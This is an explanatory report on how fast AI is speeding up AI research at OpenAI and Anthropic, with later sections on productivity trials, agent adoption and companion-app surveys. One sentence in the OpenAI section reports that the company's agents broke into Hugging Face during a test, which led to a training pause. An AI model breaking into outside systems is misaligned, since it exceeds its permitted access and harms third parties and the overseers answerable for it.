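OpenAI warns that changes in delegation may explain part of its gain, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes. This is plausible because OpenAI's September data show that the use of agents for technical help and monitoring had grown especially fast since January, and in November these two uses had the highest success rates in the table. But OpenAI also found that staff were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, which would lower success rates. Comparing March and October for a fixed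 mix of task types would settle much of this.

### More agents, and mostly human ideas

OpenAI's use of agents has grown even faster than the agents' success rates. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. This rose to $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it rose from about $7,000 to $23,000 over the same two months. In October the company's agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, eleven times as much as in May.

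These measurements all count input, so an agent that spends a night pursuing a bad idea adds as much to the total as an agent that finds a good one.

Signs of higher output are harder to interpret. In August, OpenAI researchers who ran experiments ran more of them per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown significantly, which allows more experiments with or without agents. Some evidence is only anecdotal. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

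OpenAI also asked researchers to say who had come up with the main ideas behind two of its models. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. (Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text.) For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November on the same day as the study, Infobae reports that pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

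These are recollections, and people may give themselves too much credit or forget where an idea came from. But the recollections fit what researchers said about the agents' weaknesses, such as poor judgement about which directions to pursue.

An outside experiment found similar weaknesses. The researchers behind two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions, and a team led from Princeton gave these to AI agents, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing power. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the original researchers "unambiguously rejected" both of the agents' papers. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them based on poor or synthetic data. Both runs ended with more than half of the model-use budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample,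 and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the experiment included the open-ended questions that OpenAI's scoring tends to leave out.

OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value the agents highly. In one poll, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to a 2024 model plus help from a mid-career engineer. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its own safety framework.

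OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, the agents multiply each person's work by about 1.7 (100/60). The answers were hypothetical, and the 1.7 estimate is probably too high because a team would presumably give up its least productive members first.

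### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it released Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced in September 2026. The chart covers only one period, so it shows how well Google's agents did but not how fast they were improving.

Naam uses data from both companies to argue against forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks. His figure for OpenAI's agents is 16 minutes at 80% success, which is higher than the company's unadjusted data would give because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes. By these estimates, extrapolations from benchmarks are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI progress becomes extremely fast, overshoots by a factor of more than 100. Naam bases his claim that the gap is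 widening on data from June to October.

Part of the gap comes from measuring task times differently. METR's times come from people new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may well be for a researcher who knows the company's code. Naam accepts that this could explain a factor of 10 but points out that the gap is a factor of 33. The remaining factor of 3.3 is fewer than two doublings, so if it were the only difference between benchmarks and real work, benchmarks would be about half a year ahead at the recent pace.

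The choice of an 80% success rate matters too. A rough calculation shows how much. OpenAI's two groups of tasks have midpoints of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale. Drawing METR's logistic curve through the two success rates for each month gives these time horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
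| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents hardly improved at 80% success, as Naam says, but at 50% they improved nearly as fast as models on METR's benchmark. The 50% result deserves more trust because OpenAI's October rates of 46% and 35% are fairly close to 50%, while the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. All four horizons are approximate because each month has only two data points.

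October's curve is flatter than March's, meaning that success depends less on a task's length. This could happen if agents increasingly failed for reasons that have little to do with length, such as an unclear request or a broken tool. If 10% of October's requests were impossible from the start, removing them would raise the 80% horizon from 16 to 26 minutes. If 20% were impossible, it would rise to 44 minutes. Multiplying those 44 minutes by ten, for the difference between experts and newcomers, gives a little over seven hours, close to the nine or so that benchmarks imply. Both corrections are generous, but together they could account for most of the gap.

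Selective delegation further complicates the comparison, because METR gives every model the same tasks while OpenAI's researchers choose what to give their agents. The researchers may try harder tasks as the agents get better, which would make progress look slower than it was. They may also learn which tasks suit an agent, which would make progress look faster than it was.

The replies weaken Naam's case about how fast AI is progressing more than his case about how capable it is now. Even on the most favourable reading, OpenAI's agents complete without help fewer than half of the half-day tasks people give them. Such completion rates are a better first guide than METR's time horizon to whether an agent can take over a particular job.

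### Anthropic's measure of automation

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August.

"Leads" here means level AL4 on Anthropic's scale of autonomy. Infobae explains that at this level Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The remainder could still involve a good deal of human work, possibly including the hardest part. No task that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. Anthropic also acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

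Anthropic's 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research and development, including work nobody would yet think of giving to an agent, while OpenAI's is a success rate for tasks researchers had already chosen to delegate.

The index's steep rise soon led people to extrapolate from it. Zvi quotes one forecast, by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. The published values are consistent with earlier and later dates. If the share was 1% in February, a straight line to August's 26% reaches 50% in early 2027, but an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026. Each method assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads, which seems doubtful if people delegate the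 easiest tasks first.

Anthropic's figure for code is simpler but less informative about research. Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Agents now do most of the coding, but the figure doesn't show how much faster research goes, since someone still has to decide what the code should do and check that it does it. OpenAI similarly says that its own code output is easy to count but has an uncertain relationship to progress.

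### How a large uplift becomes a small acceleration

In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, users of the company's best unreleased model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

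METR treats these answers as very weak evidence of how fast the company is progressing, because respondents put little effort into them and a gain for an individual isn't a gain for the company. METR (2026) had made similar criticisms in an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, citing the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, as well as METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

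Suppose that the twelvefold figure is accurate, but only for the work in which people use the model. Let s be the share of a researcher's working time that this work used to take, and u the factor by which AI speeds it up. The researcher's overall uplift is then

U = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/u)

If s is 60% and u is 12, U is 1 / (0.4 + 0.05), or about 2.2. If the AI were infinitely fast, U would still be only 2.5, because the other 40% of the job would take as long as before.

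Progress also depends on the computing power available for experiments, which doesn't grow just because researchers work faster. A common simplification in economics is to write the acceleration as

A = U^a

where a, between 0 and 1, measures how much progress depends on research labour as opposed to computing power. With a at one half, an uplift of 2.2 yields an acceleration of about 1.5. Under these assumptions, a researcher who is 12 times faster at most tasks works in a company that progresses 50% faster.

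The values of s and a are illustrative, and nobody has measured them well. An overall acceleration of 2 is consistent with Anthropic's staff being 12 times as productive at their whole jobs, if a is about 0.28.

Extra output also tends to be worth less than the original. A researcher who can run twelve analyses in the time one used to take will run some that weren't worth doing before, so counting all twelve as equal overstates the gain. OpenAI expects a related problem, in which the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of people's effort and limit further progress.

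### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the acceleration more directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026 its staff worked inside Anthropic, with what they called unprecedented access to internal data. Zvi reproduces their list of what they saw, including:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks
- records of training compute and of how efficiently Anthropic's algorithms used it
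- headcount, and which members of staff Anthropic credited with particular advances
- internal surveys, counts of code changes and spending on agents

They also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

Most of those who worked on METR's project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Team members still disagreed, according to METR's summary, which is reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They had reasons to doubt that progress had sped up much. Research usually gets harder as the easier improvements run out, and much past progress had depended on more computing power, so a marked acceleration would have needed a remarkable increase in something else.

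The main published evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 95% interval for this figure, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only statistical uncertainty in the index's rate of growth. METR's overall judgement of about 2 also draws on interviews and unpublished data, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR's range extends lower than the 95% interval partly because the index could be a poor measure of progress even if it is measured accurately.

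METR estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae notes that METR considers this figure very uncertain. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's speed, not of all its progress. If the company now moves at twice its old pace, the increase equals the old pace, and AI contributes 80% of that increase. Without AI's contribution, the company would move at 1.2 times its old pace. The next table shows the same calculation for both ends of METR's range.

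| Pace relative to before October 2025 | Pace without AI's share | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

So even METR's high estimate implies an acceleration from AI far below the staff's twelvefold figure. The table slightly understates AI's effect because the old pace already included some help from AI. Most of the effect came from AI assisting people, although METR saw "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

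METR lists reasons why the estimate could be too low as well as too high. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

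Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the report of about 100 pages that METR submitted. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its conclusions freely and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR concedes that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

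Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his full statement, in which he defends the redactions by saying that the details are commercially valuable and could show other developers how to move faster. The second reason is plausible, but it also means that the strongest evidence of dangerous acceleration will tend to stay secret. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules. Ajeya Cotra interprets METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in that policy.

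In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the outside reviewer METR points out that Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR later compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", even though a company preparing to sell shares might have an incentive to exaggerate its progress.

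### Spending, and the evidence from OpenAI

According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

This can be true alongside METR's finding about training compute, despite the apparent conflict, because training compute is only one input. A company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments, which METR didn't rule out as partial causes. Spending on agents is harder to classify, since an economist may count it as an ordinary increase in inputs, while METR would count its results as a contribution from AI. The distinction matters for forecasts. If better agents produce more research for the same money, each generation of models could speed up the next. But progress should slow once budgets stop growing so fast if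 most of the gain comes from buying more of everything.

OpenAI's results give little support to the idea that heavy use of agents has already doubled the pace of progress everywhere. The rise of 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index is less than 1.2 times Epoch AI's figure of 14. Even that ratio may be too high, because the two indexes use different benchmarks and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models score higher on the company's version than on the original.

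Several explanations could reconcile this with Anthropic's 1.9. Anthropic may have been catching up, as Naam argues. OpenAI also slowed some of its work after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and paused some training for two weeks. An average over more than a year would also hide an acceleration that began only in the past few months. OpenAI's agent use grew elevenfold between May and October, and much of the effect on finished models may therefore not have appeared yet.

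Another internal measure that OpenAI published in late November does show a recent change. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

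Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years must have come from later stages of training. Perplexity began to improve again with GPT-5.3, improved greatly by GPT-6.2, and improved further with an unreleased model. This fits an acceleration in 2026, but perplexity covers only pretraining and can't show whether agents, better ideas or more computing power caused the gain. Scores also depend on how a model divides text into tokens, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of held-out text.

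## People and AI at work: predictions, experiments and adoption data

AI companies are unusual workplaces because their staff get the strongest models first and know better than most people how to use them. Forecasts about work in general are about employers who buy AI tools and have to fit them into existing jobs, rules and budgets. The best evidence about these employers comes from software development, because programming tools record nearly everything programmers do.

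### Dated predictions

In 2025 the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4.1% in November 2024. The general public's median prediction was 10%. At a steady rate of growth, the experts' figure implies that the share of work hours assisted by AI will double about every 34 months, far more slowly than METR's time horizon, a measure of AI ability that has recently been doubling about every four months. The forecast covers assistance, so it could come true if people consult chatbots more often, without any agent working alone.

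The median expert also predicted that white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. This would be a marked slowdown, but far from mass unemployment.

Gartner, which sells research and advice to business executives, has made bolder forecasts about agents. Gartner (2025) predicted in June that companies would cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or poor risk controls. It also predicted that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from 0% in 2024. The press release also advertised a report for clients, a free guide and a series of conferences. Executives who fear wasting money on agents and executives who fear missing out both have a reason to buy advice, so both forecasts help Gartner's business, though either could still be right.

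The forecast about decisions is close to untestable, since Gartner doesn't define a work decision or explain how to count them. Spam filters were already making many decisions in 2024, so Gartner's 0% figure for that year depends on what counts as an agent. The forecast about cancellations is easier to test, but Gartner gives no list of projects to follow and no normal cancellation rate for comparison. Its supporting poll covered 3,412 webinar attendees, 19% of whom said their organisation had invested significantly in agents. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did, so some of the cancelled projects may never have included one.

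In its June release, Gartner also predicted that 33% of business software applications would include agents by 2028. In August, Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% would have "task-specific" agents by the end of 2026, a higher share reached at least a year sooner. The two definitions may differ, but Gartner doesn't explain how in its releases.

### Trials with and without AI

The most direct way to learn whether AI speeds people up is to randomly assign when they may use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR trial of this kind with 16 programmers. All of them contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and had worked on their project for an average of five years.

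Each programmer listed real tasks that needed doing and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the programmer could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, at $150 an hour. The researchers estimated

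S = (mean time with AI allowed) / (mean time with AI disallowed) − 1

with an adjustment for the difficulty of the tasks.

The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. A task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes, instead of the 46 they expected. Afterwards they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside economists and machine-learning experts were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI. This is a good reason to distrust any estimate of AI's speedup based on asking people how much faster they feel.

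Screen recordings suggest that when AI was allowed, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code with many unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI is more useful.

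Earlier trials had found gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomized trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found that 4,867 programmers completed 26% more tasks when they had an AI tool that suggests code as they type. The estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. The number of completed tasks can also rise without any increase in work if AI leads people to split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks in advance.

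METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning programmers appear to have gone from a slowdown to a speed-up, but both of the later intervals include zero. METR considers the new data unreliable because many people no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

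Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves two of the ten hours, or 20%. If the programmer withholds those four tasks, the trial measures no saving.

A reanalysis of METR's data suggests that the bias is in the expected direction but may not be enormous. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (by the blogger TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% across all tasks, and of 12% on those where programmers had expected AI to save a lot of time. The withheld tasks may have been more extreme, and a reanalysis can't include them.

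Agents also made the time spent on a task harder to interpret. Someone who runs three agents at once can get more done in a day even if each task takes longer from start to finish. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed programmers up, but in an earlier update METR called its data only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. METR is considering assigning each participant, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. This would stop participants from withholding tasks, but people who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part.

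### From more code to more software

Studies based on company records don't require persuading people to work without AI, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the main version.

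The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase that also reflects other changes at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12% of the extra output came when a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with continued use.

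The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, and busy developers may use more AI because they have more to do. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who haven't yet adopted AI give average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

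There was little sign that developers had gamed the target. Pull requests would have shrunk if people had split their work, but the median grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The larger size is weaker evidence of real work than it seems, since AI often writes longer code than a person would for the same purpose.

Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. On these figures, the number of changes that went without human review rose roughly ninefold. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers had to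 undo did not rise, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. Those measures would miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

The company had many advantages, including AI tools without spending limits, and He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) compares commits, or saved sets of code changes, in open-source projects before and after they adopted AI. Mean commits per month fell from 19.2 to 7.7. In a model that allowed for existing trends, there was no reliable jump at adoption and no significant change in the trend afterwards. Projects may adopt AI during a burst of work that would have faded anyway, so the fall doesn't show that AI slowed them down. But the results make it risky to assume that everyone who adopts the tools would see the company's gains.

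More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today may use it privately. The table gives their estimates of developers' output after adopting each of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

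| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The drop between commits and releases is slightly exaggerated. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, notes that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because such agents can't release software directly. Without these agents, the gain in commits is 2.4 times instead of 2.8, so most of the drop remains.

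The gains shrink again when software reaches users. Demirer and colleagues studied Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. New apps became more common overall from mid-2025, though SourceForge saw little change. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase on any of the four sites. Many of the additional apps had almost no users. They may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. People also have limited time for apps, so a new one can be useful even if it only replaces another. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which might bring benefits without any downloads.

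Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. A simplified version for one stage is

Y = (½ X^(−3) + ½ L^(−3))^(−1/3)

where Y is the stage's output, X is what arrives from the previous stage and L is human effort, all equal to 1 before AI. The equal weights are only for illustration. The exponent of −3 corresponds to the researchers' estimate of 0.25 for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. A value this low means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. If X rises to 2.8 and L stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even an infinite supply of code would raise it by just 26%.

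The limit applies only while L stays fixed and people remain necessary. A firm can hire more reviewers, or stop requiring a person to review every change, as the company with the doubling target largely did. Forecasters who predict slow progress from the weak-link argument therefore need to show that the human step will last.

### How much work people hand over

Anthropic's data on its own staff show that the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Among users in general, the longest uninterrupted turns (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled from under 25 minutes in the three months to January 2026, according to a summary of Anthropic's study on jc-aiwiki. They lengthened smoothly instead of jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that growing trust and experience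 were at least partly responsible. The median turn hardly changed, so the trend describes a small number of ambitious sessions better than ordinary use.

Adoption figures depend heavily on what researchers count. He et al. cite a survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily in 2026. In February 2026, between 22% and 29% of a sample of 128,018 GitHub projects showed signs of coding agents. Around the same time, METR put Claude Code's share of GitHub commits at about 4%. That share excludes other agents, and people often use AI without leaving a trace, but the project figure includes projects that have used agents very little. Nearly everyone can therefore be using AI long before it does most of the work.

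Adoption has gone further among heavy users. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, and that the share of GitHub projects with agent activity more than doubled after late 2025. These users chose a tool for programmers, so their habits are a poor guide to those of other office workers.

The Remote Labor Index gives a better picture of what agents could take over outside programming. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale Labs, part of a company that supplies AI training data, built it from 240 real freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. The projects include architecture, video, audio and data analysis, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Human judges compare each AI result with a paid professional's work, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.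 The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%, or six projects. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported these results:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (previous record) | 4.17% | 10 |
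| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Decoder and Import AI give 16.1% for Fable 5 rather than 15.8%, a difference of less than one project. Sampling error matters more, since with 240 projects the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 20%. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% is a doubling about every three months, close to the recent growth rate of METR's time horizon. Some of the gain came from scaffolding that the Center for AI Safety improved for the July tests. The pace can't continue for long, because three more doublings would take the rate above 100%.

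Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, note that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained. Someone has already found the client, agreed what the client wants and gathered the files, so even a very high score would leave part of a freelancer's job undone. Brand and Burnham expect scores to rise along with AI's practical usefulness, but they don't think high scores would mean that AI had automated whole professions.

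Newer models do better on another set of professional tasks, though the two sets are hard to compare. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 tasks with verifiable outcomes from 55 sub-industries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of them, Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. Gemini 4 Carbon passes only four more tasks than GPT-6 Astra. Work with a verifiable outcome is probably easier for agents than a design or a film that has to satisfy a human judge.

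### Entry-level hiring

If AI replaces workers, the effect may appear first among beginners, because employers often give them small, well-defined tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that people with up to one year of experience made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 top technology companies in late 2025, down from 15% in both 2019 and 2023.

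The fall is large, but its cause is unclear. LEAP forecasters named AI and wider economic conditions as possible causes. The share can also fall if companies hire as many beginners as before but a larger number of experienced staff. It returned to 15% in 2023, so it had not been falling steadily before then, which is equally consistent with AI and a hiring slump. To separate the effects of AI from those of a slump, researchers would need to compare beginners in jobs that AI can do with beginners at the same firms in jobs that it can't.

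The median expert expected the share to be 7.8% in 2040, while the median superforecaster expected 10%. Neither group predicted a full recovery or an end to entry-level hiring. Both groups made their forecasts in November and December 2025, before the jump in the Remote Labor Index.

### Do institutions set the pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that capable AI might change work slowly. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy profoundly but over decades. They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning them into useful products, adopting those products, and reorganising work around them. Each step has its own obstacles. Factory owners, for instance, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and production lines. Testing and regulation slow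 adoption further where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

The software company's experience supports part of this argument. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the second figure isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. Old code may be like an old factory in this respect, though the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages, which may explain part of the difference. The shrinking gains that Demirer and colleagues measured also fit the argument, since the later stages still rely on people.

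The change in code review fits less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will change slowly. The company moved from mostly human to mostly automated review within months, and accepted less human scrutiny to do so. It gave up an established safeguard soon after its managers set a target that made the safeguard inconvenient. But software is an easy case, because mistakes are usually reversible and few laws require a person to approve a change. A hospital couldn't reorganise its checks so freely. Rapid change in software is therefore weak evidence against slow change in medicine, whereas slow gains in software would be stronger evidence that medicine will change slowly too.

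The comparison with electricity is also limited because an AI agent might help a workplace adapt to it by rewriting old code, testing it and training the staff, while an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory. If agents become good at this work, the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could shrink as AI improves. The older repositories would be a good place to look for the first signs of this.

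Rapid growth in AI companies' revenue does not refute the argument, because customers' spending on AI can grow much faster than their output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7 over the same period, so the cost of AI per pull request increased roughly twelvefold. An AI company with many such customers would report very fast revenue growth while its customers' output rose moderately.

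The spending may still be worthwhile. METR paid its first group of programmers $150 an hour, and at that rate $856 buys less than six hours of work. AI therefore has to save each developer only that much time a month to cover its cost. So employers can have good reason to buy a lot of AI long before they reorganise around it.

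## Companions, wearables and brain implants

Employers can check their own records to see how staff use AI, but researchers studying its use in private life mostly have to ask people. Small changes in the question produce very different answers.

### How many people have an AI companion?

In February 2026, 4% of American adults said they had ever used chatbots for companionship and 10% said they used them for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). In May, Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% had ever used an AI companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. Also in May, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classed 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users".

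Use of AI for companionship can't have grown sevenfold or more in three months, so most of the gap must come from differences in the surveys' questions. The Elon researchers counted as "companion users" anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One purpose was to amuse or entertain themselves, which 66% of these users had done. Only 20% had turned to AI for company when lonely, which is about 5% of all adult internet users and close to Pew's 4%.

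The polling firm Verasight asked "Have you ever used AI companion apps?" without defining the term, so some people may well have counted ChatGPT or a voice assistant. Far fewer people seem to use dedicated companion apps. In the Elon survey, 8% of companion users, or about 2% of adult internet users, had used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters.

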